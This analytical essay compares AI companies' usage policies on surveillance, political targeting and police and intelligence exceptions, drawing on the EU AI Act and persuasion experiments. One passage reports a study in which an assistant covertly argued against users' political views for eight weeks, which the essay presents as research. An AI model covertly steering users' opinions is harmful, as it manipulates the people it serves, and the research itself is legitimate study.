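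More than one policy can apply at once. A business that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud may do only what both Anthropic's and Amazon's policies allow. An agency that ran Muse Glimmer on its own computers would have no surveillance clause to follow, but if it used the model through Microsoft's cloud, it would have to follow Microsoft's clause.

### Wording from the EU AI Act

Anthropic forbids customers to sort people by their biometric data to infer their trade union membership, among other things. That example probably comes from European law, since an American software company would be unlikely to think of it on its own. European data protection law has long treated union membership as sensitive, and the European Union's AI Act includes it in Article 5, which lists the uses of AI that the Act prohibits.

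As adopted in 2024, Article 5 had eight entries, which OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* summarises for customers. Two concern manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities. The other six concern watching or classifying people, and versions of all six appear in company policies:

- **Social scoring.** The Act prohibits scores that lead to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. OpenAI bans classifying people by their social behaviour without requiring any bad result. Anthropic allows scores for trustworthiness or social behaviour if the person consents or receives notice.
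- **Predicting crime.** The Act prohibits predictions based solely on profiling or personality. OpenAI and Microsoft keep the word "solely", while Anthropic names predictive policing as a prohibited use without that qualification.
- **Facial recognition databases.** Microsoft repeats the Act's ban on "untargeted scraping" of faces from the internet or CCTV. OpenAI bans any such database that lacks the consent of the people in it.
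- **Reading emotions.** The Act's ban covers workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI follows it closely. Anthropic keeps the exception but applies the ban everywhere, and Microsoft applies its own ban everywhere without that exception.
- **Biometric categories.** Anthropic and Microsoft repeat the Act's list of forbidden inferences, from race and political opinions to sexual orientation, in the same order.
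- **Live identification in public places.** The Act restricts police use but permits it for purposes such as finding missing people. OpenAI's rule applies to every customer and lists no such purposes.

Similar wording alone would not prove that the companies copied the legislature, but there is other evidence. Microsoft says it designed its code to align better with emerging regulation, citing the AI Act as an example. OpenAI revised its policies on 29 January 2025 to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", four days before Article 5 began to apply. Anthropic gives no source for its clause, but its phrase about scoring people's "trustworthiness" resembles the European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act more than the final text, so the company may have borrowed the wording before the Act was finalised.

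When a company copies a legal prohibition into a worldwide policy, it extends the prohibition to people the legislature could not protect. The AI Act applies mainly within Europe and exempts systems used exclusively for national security, but a company's version can bind a retailer in Texas or an intelligence agency in Asia. This complicates the defense of company rules as democratic, because the policy governs people who had no vote for the legislators behind its wording. The people it protects outside Europe may still welcome it.

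A usage policy that copies a surveillance ban from Article 5 of the EU AI Act protects people less than the Act does. A regulator or court decides whether a company has breached Article 5, and the fine can reach 7% of the company's worldwide turnover. A customer that breaches the copied rule can lose its account, but only if the provider notices and chooses to act. The provider can also waive its own rule by contract, but it cannot waive the Act.

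A company that copies a rule from Article 5 of the EU AI Act can also apply it only in some regions. The Ledger, a newsletter that tracks changes in companies' terms, published two reports about Meta in 2026 that are hard to reconcile. *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* reports that Meta deleted six prohibitions modelled on Article 5 from its global terms for Meta AI. *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes* reports that Meta added six such prohibitions to its global acceptable use policy. Meta may have moved them from one document to the other. The reports don't establish what Meta now forbids outside Europe, and a user there would have to read several documents to find out.

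### The pledge Google withdrew

Google's consent rule applies to its customers. Until February 2025, the company also had a published promise about its own conduct. In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google issued AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included technology that gathers or uses information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", as well as weapons.

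On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and the Google executive James Manyika explained the change by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. The new principles commit Google to human oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

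Google's old surveillance pledge was vague, since states accept very different norms and Google never specified which ones it meant, but it did name something the company would not build. The replacement describes a process for weighing projects, which could approve almost any of them. Google's ban on customers tracking people without consent, last modified in December 2024, did not depend on the pledge, so customers' obligations stayed the same. But people inside and outside Google lost a commitment they could cite when objecting to a contract.

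### What the arithmetic says about mass monitoring

One reason to treat mass monitoring differently from targeted tracking is statistical. Suppose a state scans the messages of 10 million people to find 1,000 who are planning attacks. Its system flags 99% of the planners (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

The system flags 990 of the planners and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,000 other people, which is 99,990. About 1% of the 100,980 people it flags are planners.

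In general, if *p* is the share of real targets in the population, the share of flags that are right is

sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

Here *p* is one in 10,000. Innocent people outnumber planners so heavily that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half its flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,100, compared with one in 100 now.

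The same system does much better on a short list. If detectives ran it on 100 people whom other evidence had linked to a plot, and 10 of them were involved, they could expect about ten correct flags and one wrong one. This is a good reason to require some suspicion before a search. There is also a reason not to let a flag trigger an arrest, since police acting on the mass scan's flags would arrest about 101 innocent people for every planner.

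The scan still narrows the search, since a randomly chosen person has a one in 10,000 chance of being a planner and a flagged person has a chance of about one in 102. A second test with the same accuracy would leave roughly 980 planners and 1,000 innocent people if its errors were independent of the first test's. They often would not be, because both tests might well flag a novelist researching a bombing. The second test would also require somebody to look more closely at the private lives of nearly 100,000 innocent people.

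The arithmetic also doesn't help when the state is looking for something common. Suppose the government wants to find its critics, and 2 million of the 10 million people qualify. The same system would correctly flag 1,980,000 of them and wrongly flag 80,000 other people, so 96% of its flags would be right. Better accuracy makes this programme worse for the people it targets. Improved models would remove an objection based only on false alarms, but not the objection that the state has no business compiling such a list. No provider in the table makes its surveillance ban depend on an error rate, which seems right.

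### Location data, online criticism and staff monitoring

Phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers buy and resell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's historical location records from a phone company. US agencies have since bought location data from brokers without a warrant. A security agency could buy such data and ask a model to work out who regularly visits a particular mosque.

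Anthropic's clause fits this case well because it covers previously collected data, whoever collected it. The agency's best reply is that users consented when they installed the app. Anthropic does not specify what a person must have consented to, but its examples, fraud screening on an account and consumer apps where the user opted in, suggest consent to that particular tracking. Few people who install a weather app agree to let a security agency track their prayers. The broker is less restricted, because Anthropic prohibits compiling profiles for sale without people's agreement only "in furtherance of" some other prohibited use. A broker that sells to advertisers might therefore comply, while one that knowingly supplies the agency would not.

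Amazon's rule allows the agency to go ahead if the purchase and analysis are lawful. OpenAI's answer depends on what "unauthorized" means. The agency would argue that whatever the law does not forbid is authorised, while a critic would reply that a legislature that never considered the practice has not authorised it. OpenAI's principles support either reading. The agency would also be inferring a sensitive trait, people's religion. OpenAI objects to that only if the government then uses the trait to disadvantage them, so it might allow a database of worshippers that nobody had yet acted on.

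Suppose an immigration agency records online posts that criticise it, along with the names of the people who wrote them. The posts are public, so rules about "private" information fit badly. Anthropic's clause covers monitoring a person's online activities, whether public or private. Google's and Microsoft's consent rules probably apply too, at least once the agency follows particular people over time. OpenAI's usage policy could apply if political opinions count as sensitive information. OpenAI's principles clearly forbid retaliation, but retaliation happens after the logging, and people who know that the agency keeps a file of its critics may stop posting before it uses the file.

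A public agency has good reasons to read complaints. If thousands of applicants post that the agency has lost their documents, it should find out. Anthropic's exemption for aggregated or anonymised analysis handles this sensibly, because the agency can count the complaints and read what they describe without recording who made them. A rule based only on whether the posts were public would not distinguish between counting complaints and compiling a list of critics.

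In the third case, a company uses a model to read its employees' messages, log their movements around the office and rate their mood on video calls. OpenAI's ban on mass domestic surveillance doesn't apply, since it concerns governments. Rules based on consent do apply, but an employee who refuses may lose the job. For this reason, European data protection authorities generally doubt that workers can consent freely. Microsoft requires "valid" consent, which allows for that objection, while Google and Anthropic require consent but don't specify that it be valid.

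The rules borrowed from Article 5 are more helpful than the general ones for deciding whether an employer may monitor workers' moods. OpenAI bans inferring emotions in the workplace, Anthropic and Microsoft ban it more widely, and an employee's signed consent does not lift any of these bans. Anthropic does permit customers to evaluate a worker's "performance or behavior" under the same conditions it sets for ranking job applicants. So an employer may have Claude assess the quality of a worker's reports but may not have it track the worker's private conversations without consent. Anthropic's policy does not clearly permit or prohibit a lot of ordinary office monitoring that falls between these two cases, such as measuring how quickly someone answers email.

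### Protecting a state's own residents first

Only OpenAI's principles, among the texts in the table, limit a ban to "domestic" surveillance, and there is a serious argument for that limit. The word "domestic" was also prominent in the dispute over the Pentagon's contracts.

A government has powers over its own residents that it lacks over almost anyone else. It can arrest them, tax them, take their children into care and close their newspapers. If it also knows whom they meet and what they read, it can identify the organisers of an opposition party before the party forms. OpenAI gives this danger to accountability as its reason for the ban. Spying on a foreign country's officials does not usually threaten a state's own elections.

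States also have a recognised need for foreign intelligence. They cannot send detectives with a warrant into a hostile country, and intercepted messages may be the only warning of an attack. A provider that banned all monitoring of foreigners would have to refuse work that most democracies consider legitimate. OpenAI's definition of "domestic" is at least broad. It covers everyone within a government's jurisdiction, so an undocumented migrant or a visiting student has the same protection as a citizen.

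The objection starts from Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which provides that "no one" shall be subjected to arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy and makes no exception for foreigners. In 2014 the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty, told the United States that its surveillance should meet tests of legality, proportionality and necessity regardless of the nationality or location of the people monitored. The United States has long disputed that the treaty binds it outside its own territory. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court held that German constitutional rights protect foreigners abroad against surveillance by the country's foreign intelligence service.

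The argument from accountability can also support extending the ban to people abroad. If the ban exists because political control may fail, they need it at least as much as people at home, since they have no vote and can rarely sue effectively. Their own government may protect them, but it may also be a partner in the monitoring. Two friendly states could each monitor the other's population and exchange the results without monitoring their own.

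The two positions are compatible if a provider treats the domestic ban as an extra protection and sets a lower minimum for everyone else. That minimum could allow foreign intelligence collection that is lawful, necessary for a specific purpose and proportionate to it, but would usually rule out bulk collection on a whole foreign population. OpenAI has parts of such a minimum. It will not support gross violations of human rights anywhere, and it considers a government's respect for human rights when choosing partners. But a programme can violate the privacy of millions of foreigners without legally counting as a gross violation, and an approved government partner may be able to set aside the general privacy rule in OpenAI's usage policy.

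The reach of OpenAI's ban also depends on what "within its jurisdiction" means. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that when British agencies intercepted and searched communications in Britain, people living abroad could rely on their right to privacy against the United Kingdom. The ban protects many foreigners if OpenAI reads "jurisdiction" that way, but not if it takes the word to mean territory. Whether the ban protects people under military occupation, such as the Palestinians whose phone calls Israel's Unit 8200 stored on Microsoft's cloud, would also depend on which reading OpenAI chooses.

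Exiles fare worst under a territorial definition of prohibited surveillance. A government still wants to find a dissident who flees abroad, and it may be able to threaten relatives who stayed behind. OpenAI's ban on mass domestic surveillance applies while the dissident lives in the country, but once they cross the border, the same government could use the same model to follow them without the surveillance counting as domestic.

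## How policies define prohibited political uses

Political targeting means choosing or tailoring political messages for particular voters or groups using data about them. A government can use a model to find its critics and decide what to tell them. Political parties do something milder in most elections, when they use a voter database to choose which doors to knock on and what to say there. OpenAI prohibits political targeting. Anthropic also prohibited it until November 2026, when it dropped the rule.

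### Four activities that policies run together

If a volunteer in a mayoral election asks a model to write a leaflet for her candidate, she is using it for advocacy. If she signs the leaflet "Elm Street Parents" and no such group exists, she is deceiving people about who is speaking. If she gives the model a list of voters so that tenants read about rents and homeowners read about property tax, she is targeting people by their personal data. If she writes to the rival's supporters that the race is already lost and they may as well stay home, she is discouraging them from voting.

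Targeting voters, making false claims, hiding who wrote a message and discouraging people from voting can each happen without the others, and an objection to one may not apply to the rest. For example, a targeted leaflet or a letter that talks people out of voting can be true and properly signed.

For political uses, most large providers have rules only against deception. Google forbids misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes when the aim is to deceive. Microsoft's code prohibits deceptive content about elections, Amazon's policy prohibits intentional disinformation, and Meta's Llama policy prohibits disinformation and fake online engagement. Microsoft also bans inferring sensitive information without consent, which would probably prohibit a campaign from guessing voters' politics.

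| Text | Bans advocacy? | Bans hiding who is speaking? | Bans targeting by personal data? | Bans discouraging people from voting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Yes | Yes, for impersonation and fake personas | Not named | Yes, at least if misleading |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | No, apart from some vote solicitation | Yes | Yes | Only by deception or intimidation |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No | Yes | Not named | Only by deception or intimidation |
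| OpenAI | Yes, at scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Llama 4 | Not named | If it amounts to deception | Not named | Only by deception |
| DeepSeek R1 and Qwen, open licences | No limits | No limits | No limits | No limits |

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy barred businesses from running targeted campaigns, and from political advocacy and lobbying generally. In June 2024, Anthropic extended the ban on advocacy to every user, telling them not to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" or try to influence officials' policy decisions. Read literally, this stopped a student from drafting a debate speech in favour of nuclear power and a resident from writing to the council about a dangerous junction. The section on politics no longer mentioned targeting, but its ban on advocacy also covered targeted campaign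 messages.

In September 2025, after users complained, Anthropic replaced the blanket prohibition with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses, as Neowin reported. The company is the source for the complaints, but the 2024 wording makes them plausible. The new text still restricted some honest campaigning. It barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", along with systematic vote solicitation that could undermine election integrity. A party could now use Claude to write its emails, but not to work out which voters should get which email.

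Neither clause is in the current text. Anthropic has shortened the section's title from "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes or Engage in Targeted Campaign Activities" to "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes". The remaining prohibitions concern ways to cheat: automated messages to voters that hide their artificial origin, fabricated statements by candidates, false information about voting procedures, interference with vote counting, and suppression of turnout through deception or intimidation. A new section on deceptive campaigns covers fake accounts and hidden sponsorship.

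Anthropic announced this change under the heading "Refocusing our elections section" and said that it had refined its political restrictions in every version of the policy. Further complaints from campaigns may have prompted the change, since customer feedback is one of the company's stated reasons for its yearly updates. Anthropic may also have judged that targeting does little harm, and the word "refocusing" fits either explanation.

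By April 2026, Anthropic wanted Claude to help create campaign content, a use its policy had prohibited less than two years earlier. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of 600 election prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate, and gives creating campaign content as an example of a legitimate request.

Other clauses still restrict some targeting. Anthropic's consent rule on tracking covers people's online activities and associations, so it should prohibit a campaign from reading voters' posts to learn what frightens them. Its rule against scoring people's "social behavior" without notice or consent might even apply to campaigns' scores of how likely voters are to turn out, though the drafters probably did not have these in mind. Sorting an ordinary voter file by age, district and party registration now seems to be allowed.

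### OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging

OpenAI's ban on campaigning is narrower than Anthropic's was in 2024 because of how OpenAI defines the term. Its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. OpenAI separately prohibits lobbying, election interference and "demobilization". The rules apply to every user, including people who don't work for a campaign.

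A campaign may use OpenAI's services to write internal memos, plan events, summarise polling, analyse data and brainstorm slogans. It may also have ChatGPT draft a speech or a script, as long as a person delivers it. It may not use the services to produce campaign emails, texts, robocalls or social media posts, to run a chatbot that talks to voters, or to assess which voter or donor should receive which message. Individualised or segmented messages break the rule even if a human reviews each one before it goes out.

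Under OpenAI's policy, a candidate may have ChatGPT write a speech that two million people watch on television, but a local party may not have it write a text message to 300 members. The distinction makes more sense as a limit on how many messages a campaign can produce than on how many people each message reaches, because somebody still has to give each speech. But OpenAI gives no number for what counts as "scaled", so a volunteer who wants help with one newsletter has to guess whether it is allowed.

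OpenAI says its limits on political uses are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That reason supports a temporary rule, but OpenAI doesn't say what would count as having adapted.

### What experiments have found about tailoring

The usual fear about targeting is that a model that knows a voter's age, party and worries will find the argument that persuades that voter. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this in three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Each participant rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale before and after a conversation with one of 19 models. In the treatment groups, the model tried to move participants towards a set position on one of 707 issues.

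The researchers gave some models personal information about the participants. In the simplest version, the model's instructions included the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. In others, the researchers also used nine demographic and political details, such as age and party affiliation, to train the model or to choose its most persuasive replies. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points of persuasion across all the methods (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

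Other techniques increased persuasion much more. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.34 points, and telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. Special training made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Where these techniques increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

Some researchers still describe personalisation as decisive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. If the chance of persuasion started at 50%, it would rise to about 64%, which is still a large increase. However, the experiment compared GPT-4, given personal data, with human debaters who had none, so part of the gap may come from replacing a person with a model. *Sensed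 but Not Told* (2026) summarises the wider literature as mixed: messages tailored to people's personalities or values can beat generic ones, but other large studies find that targeting adds little to a strong generic prompt.

The effect may also depend on the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) mentions an earlier study in which both random and optimised messages changed opinions on universal basic income, but only targeted messages clearly changed opinions on an immigration policy. The models in Hackenburg's experiments are also now old, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they went no further than GPT-4.5 and a test version of Grok 3. A newer model that can draw on years of a person's conversations might use personal data more persuasively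 than those models did with nine details.

In their own experiment, Velez and colleagues examined a different concern, that a chatbot people use every day could quietly influence their views. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one group, the assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

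Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly income of $1,500, the researchers estimated a difference of 1 percentage point for the covert version and 21 for the open one. The covert version failed mostly because the assistant had few chances to bring up the policy. Although participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about economics, the assistant never mentioned the policy to 40% of the covert group.

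Campaigns use data to decide whom to contact as well as to tailor their arguments. If a campaign can hold 10,000 conversations and one voter in ten is undecided, calling at random will reach about 1,000 undecided voters. Calling from a list on which half the voters are undecided will reach 5,000, even if the arguments are no more persuasive. Hackenburg's experiments could not detect this benefit because the researchers, not a campaign, decided who took part.

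### Whether to ban targeting, scale or deception

The experiments give little support for banning tailored arguments on the grounds that tailoring makes them more persuasive. There are better reasons to restrict tailoring, and they apply whether or not the messages persuade anyone. A party can promise rent control to tenants and no rent control to landlords without being caught if nobody sees both messages. Voters may also reasonably object to a party compiling a file on them at all.

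Caution about scale has more support. An open conversation with a model changes people's stated views by a meaningful amount, and a campaign can hold a very large number of these conversations cheaply. But canvassers change minds too, and democracies generally encourage canvassing. Velez and colleagues also think that experiments with arranged conversations overstate the danger, since people can decline to talk politics with a chatbot. OpenAI's rule prohibits a message to 10,000 people whether it is accurate or false.

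Hackenburg's finding on accuracy is the best experimental argument for any of the bans, specifically those on false claims. A campaign that optimises only for persuasion may spread falsehoods without deciding to. Neither experiment compared messages from a named sponsor with the same messages from a hidden one, so the case for banning fake speakers has to rest on something else, such as voters' need to know whose interests a speaker represents. That need seems sufficient, since someone reading praise of a new motorway would want to know that the construction company wrote it.

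### A small party with no paid staff

Five volunteers run a new party that is contesting 12 council seats. They want leaflets, a weekly email and replies to residents' questions, and they have only their evenings to produce them.

Anthropic's 2024 policy barred a political party from using its models to produce leaflets and emails for voters. The 2025 policy allowed these, but not a different version for each voter. The current policy also allows personalized versions, provided the content is true and the party doesn't hide that it is the source. If the party sets up a chatbot for residents, the chatbot has to disclose that it is an AI.

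OpenAI would let volunteers in a council election plan their campaign and draft speeches, but not write their mass emails. The ban affects an established party much less, because it employs someone to write its emails. It may also employ someone who can run an open model such as DeepSeek R1, whose licence has no political restrictions. The counterargument is that the established party would gain more than the volunteers if both had unlimited use of the best models, because it has better data and a bigger budget. That could well be true in a national race. But in a council election, volunteers who can't use AI to write their emails often send nothing, so a ban on mass messaging probably protects the incumbents.

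### A turnout drive in a minority language

A community group wants to remind Somali-speaking citizens to vote and tell them where their polling stations are. It supports no party.

OpenAI's definition of campaigning doesn't seem to cover a neutral voting reminder for a city's Somali speakers, since the reminder doesn't advocate for a candidate, party or ballot measure. The word "implied" in the definition could cause trouble if most of those speakers vote the same way and a rival party complains that the drive is partisan in effect. Finding the recipients is harder, because a group that uses a model to guess from surnames who speaks Somali is having it infer ethnicity, and OpenAI restricts inferring sensitive attributes. Asking mosques, shops and language schools to pass the message on would avoid this problem.

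Anthropic's 2025 clause could have stopped the group from using Claude to identify Somali-speaking voters who missed the last election, because that is arguably vote targeting based on individual data. The current text allows it unless one of the privacy rules applies, which is a good argument for deleting the clause. The group still needs a fluent speaker to check the translation, since Anthropic prohibits false information about voting procedures and doesn't limit the rule to deliberate falsehoods.

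Someone who wanted to keep these citizens from voting could use the same list. Sending them the wrong election date would break every policy in the table except the open licences. OpenAI's ban on demobilisation also appears to cover sending them true but discouraging stories, such as the broken promises of the party they usually support. Anthropic now prohibits discouraging voters only when it involves deception or intimidation, so its policy no longer clearly forbids honest discouragement aimed at selected individuals, which the 2025 targeting clause would have covered. Anthropic's general ban on ethnic discrimination might protect the Somali speakers, but it would not protect students or the residents of one housing estate.

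### An opposition movement where opposition is illegal

In a one-party state, a banned movement wants to write leaflets calling for free elections. Its members will go to prison if the police identify them.

Anthropic's policy fails badly when opposition members live in a country where writing their leaflet is a crime. Users may not violate "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction", so these members can't use Claude to write it. The policy also bans intentionally concealing the sponsorship of content meant to influence public opinion, but signing the leaflet would lead the police to them. The ruling party breaks neither rule when it uses Claude and the state's files on voters to tailor its own signed, legal messages to them. Opposition members in exile are better off because the laws of the country they live in apply instead. They still can't hide who is behind a leaflet,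 even if naming its sponsor would endanger relatives at home.

Under OpenAI's rules, leaflets for a political party could count as scaled campaigning, and a call to boycott a rigged election could count as demobilisation, although a boycott may be the only form of opposition left. In 2021, Hong Kong made it a crime during an election period to publicly incite people to abstain or cast blank ballots. Anthropic's rule on turnout would permit a truthful call for a boycott, but its rule on local law would prohibit one in Hong Kong. The hosted services of Baidu and DeepSeek, whose terms follow the Chinese guidance on subverting state power, would presumably refuse to help with either the leaflets or the boycott call.

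A better rule on deception would depend on what the speaker is hiding. Someone who runs 500 fake accounts misleads readers about how many people agree with them, while a dissident who leaves their name off a leaflet hides only the identity of someone who could be arrested for it. The distinction matters in democracies too, since the US Supreme Court protected anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Anthropic already exempts clearly disclosed parody from its disinformation rules, and it could similarly exempt people who stay anonymous to avoid persecution.

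### Who gains from a broad ban and who from a narrow one

A ban on all scaled campaigning spares voters a lot of messages. It also spares the provider from judging whether a particular campaign is honest and from being accused of helping one side. But it favours parties that already have staff, money and well-known candidates over groups that can't afford an alternative to AI.

A ban limited to deception favours newcomers and whoever holds the best data on voters, and it lets the provider sell to more customers. The people on the voter lists lose out, and they generally don't know that a model has sorted them.

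Neither kind of ban affects most people who bring politics to a chatbot. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week before the American midterms. It found that 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting and that about one conversation in 50,000 broke Anthropic's election rules. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the share about elections passed 5% on Election Day and that most people wanted information. The 2025 ban on targeting was still in force during the October sample, so ordinary users rarely ran into it. But the figures come from Claude's consumer app, and a company building campaign software would normally connect to the model directly.

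A rule between the two is possible. A European Union regulation that began to apply in October 2025 allows online political advertisers to target people with personal data only if those people provided the data and explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. It also forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Providers that copied their biometric rules from the AI Act could copy this rule too. The volunteers could still email everyone who signed up, and the community group could still write to its own members. The rule would not stop a party from telling its consenting subscribers contradictory things, so a provider might also require campaigns to publish every version of a message they send. The provider would also need a separate ban on singling out individuals to discourage them from voting, even with true information.

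## Exceptions for police and national security agencies

A detective with a warrant may read a suspect's messages, which almost nobody else may lawfully do. A usage policy written for the general public will probably forbid this kind of work, so a provider that wants police forces and intelligence agencies as customers needs a way to make exceptions. An exception lets a named customer, or a class of customers, do what the published policy forbids others to do.

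Some providers publish a list of tasks that police may use a model for. Others approve uses one at a time, or sign a contract that changes the rules for a single agency. If a provider's policy doesn't mention police, a force can do whatever the general rules don't prohibit.

### Anthropic's list of police tasks

Anthropic's 2023 policy barred businesses from using Claude for "any law enforcement application", with two exceptions for American agencies. These agencies could use it for back-office work such as accounting and summarising documents. They could also analyse data to find missing persons, as long as this did not impair anyone's civil liberties. In June 2024, Anthropic opened both exceptions to police forces in general, and mentioned staff training and human trafficking cases among the permitted uses.

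With a list like this, an officer can quickly check whether Claude may help with payroll, but other tasks are harder to classify. Summarising 3,000 messages from a seized phone, for example, is document summarisation, but it is also detective work, and few people would call it a back-office task.

Anthropic dropped its list of permitted police uses in September 2025, saying that the new wording stated its existing rules more plainly and did not change what it allowed. The section's title suggests a bigger change. In 2024, the title barred customers from using Claude for "Law Enforcement" purposes. The 2025 title, which Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes, barred only "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes". The old text forbade every police use that was not on the list, while the new title implied that police could use Claude for anything the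 section did not prohibit. Anthropic may well have meant to allow the same tasks as before, but the default matters for tasks that nobody had thought of.

The current text keeps the 2025 approach and adds detail. Anthropic now forbids customers to "make or suggest" decisions in law enforcement, including decisions to investigate, charge or arrest someone. It lists monitoring in police investigations as a prohibited form of tracking. It also bans any law enforcement application that impairs people's liberty or human rights, but permits "legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies or courts". That could cover only legal analysis or analysis of any kind, and a police force would prefer the wider reading.

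| Police task | June 2024 policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the payroll | Allowed | Allowed |
| Researching case law | Unclear | Allowed |
| Translating a witness's statement | Forbidden, unless it counts as back-office work | Allowed, if the model does not suggest a decision |
| Searching phone records for a missing adult | Allowed, if it respects civil liberties | Apparently forbidden without a special contract |
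| Suggesting whom to investigate | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Anthropic bans tracking people without their consent, including through old records, and an adult who has disappeared can't consent. Its earlier policies made an exception for searches for missing adults, but the current one does not, which is probably an oversight.

### A contract for one agency

Since June 2024, Anthropic's usage policy has provided for tailored contracts with government customers, and a police force that needs more than the policy allows can ask for one. The wording covers both town police departments and spy agencies. It ties the exception to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities", so an agency with wide legal powers can ask for a wide exception.

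Anthropic's *Expanding Access to Claude for Government*, also from June 2024, described the first exceptions the company had written. They let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law authorised it. An agency could, for example, look for human traffickers, uncover another state's secret attempts at influence or sabotage, or spot signs of military action early enough for diplomats to head it off. The bans on disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies.

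The announcement gives more detail than the clause, because it names purposes and lists the rules that the contracts did not change. But it does not name the agencies or give their number. It also limited the exceptions, "at present", to models at AI Safety Level 2, Anthropic's category for models with only early signs of dangerous capabilities. The clause in the usage policy has no such limit, and Anthropic released its first model above that level in May 2025. By September 2025 the company had built Claude Gov, a version of Claude for intelligence agencies, and a representative told Gizmodo that Claude was available across the US intelligence community.

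### How OpenAI added the police

OpenAI used to require its approval for national security and intelligence work, but not for police work. Its October 2025 policy, in a copy kept by the software company Databricks, prohibited use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". That sentence did not mention police forces. They had to follow the general rules, such as the ban on live biometric identification in public places, and have a human review their high-stakes decisions.

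OpenAI's November 2026 policy adds "law enforcement" to the uses that need approval. In deciding whether to approve a use, the company considers who the partner is, what it wants to do, which safeguards apply and what it promises about compliance. OpenAI also extended its rule on human review from high-stakes decisions to high-stakes actions, which include submissions. A program that filed warrant applications by itself would now seem to break the rule even if a judge decided every application.

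OpenAI does not define "law enforcement purposes". A sergeant who uses ChatGPT to shorten a press release presumably doesn't need approval, but the policy has no exemption for back-office work.

The limits of an approval are also unclear. OpenAI tells customers they may "never" use its services for a list of privacy violations that includes live biometric identification. But this list is not among the rules that OpenAI says bind every customer, so a police force could in principle get permission for something on it.

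### OpenAI's national security principles

OpenAI judges these requests against its Principles for National Security Partnerships, which it drafted with input from staff and an outside national security expert and published in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the principles cover both existing and new contracts. They rule out mass domestic surveillance, though the definition allows much surveillance that is authorised by statute. They also set limits on automated decisions, the use of force and the evasion of oversight.

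OpenAI will not support a system that makes or automatically triggers a decision with direct consequences for an identifiable person's rights, liberty, safety, legal status or access to essential services. For example, software may not determine by itself that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance or arrest. Anthropic's published rule is stricter and forbids using a program to suggest whom to investigate, even if it only ranks 50 suspects and leaves the choice to a detective. OpenAI could approve that program if the detective exercised real judgment.

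OpenAI recognises that human review can become a formality. The principles require judgment that is "meaningful in practice" and mention reviewers who defer to the system or lack the time to assess its output. An officer who had to check 400 recommended detentions in an eight-hour shift would have 72 seconds for each. OpenAI sets no minimum review time and doesn't say how often a reviewer would have to disagree with the system to show that the review is real.

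OpenAI's rule on force excludes weapons that select and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation, but it doesn't require a human to approve each strike. People must decide in advance what type of target the system may attack, where, for how long and under what constraints. Under this wording, a commander could apparently send armed drones into a valley for two hours to attack tanks and let the drones choose which ones. OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon bars any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, which sounds stricter. The company considers the rule and the agreement consistent, and they can be, because a contract may add limits that OpenAI's principles don't require.

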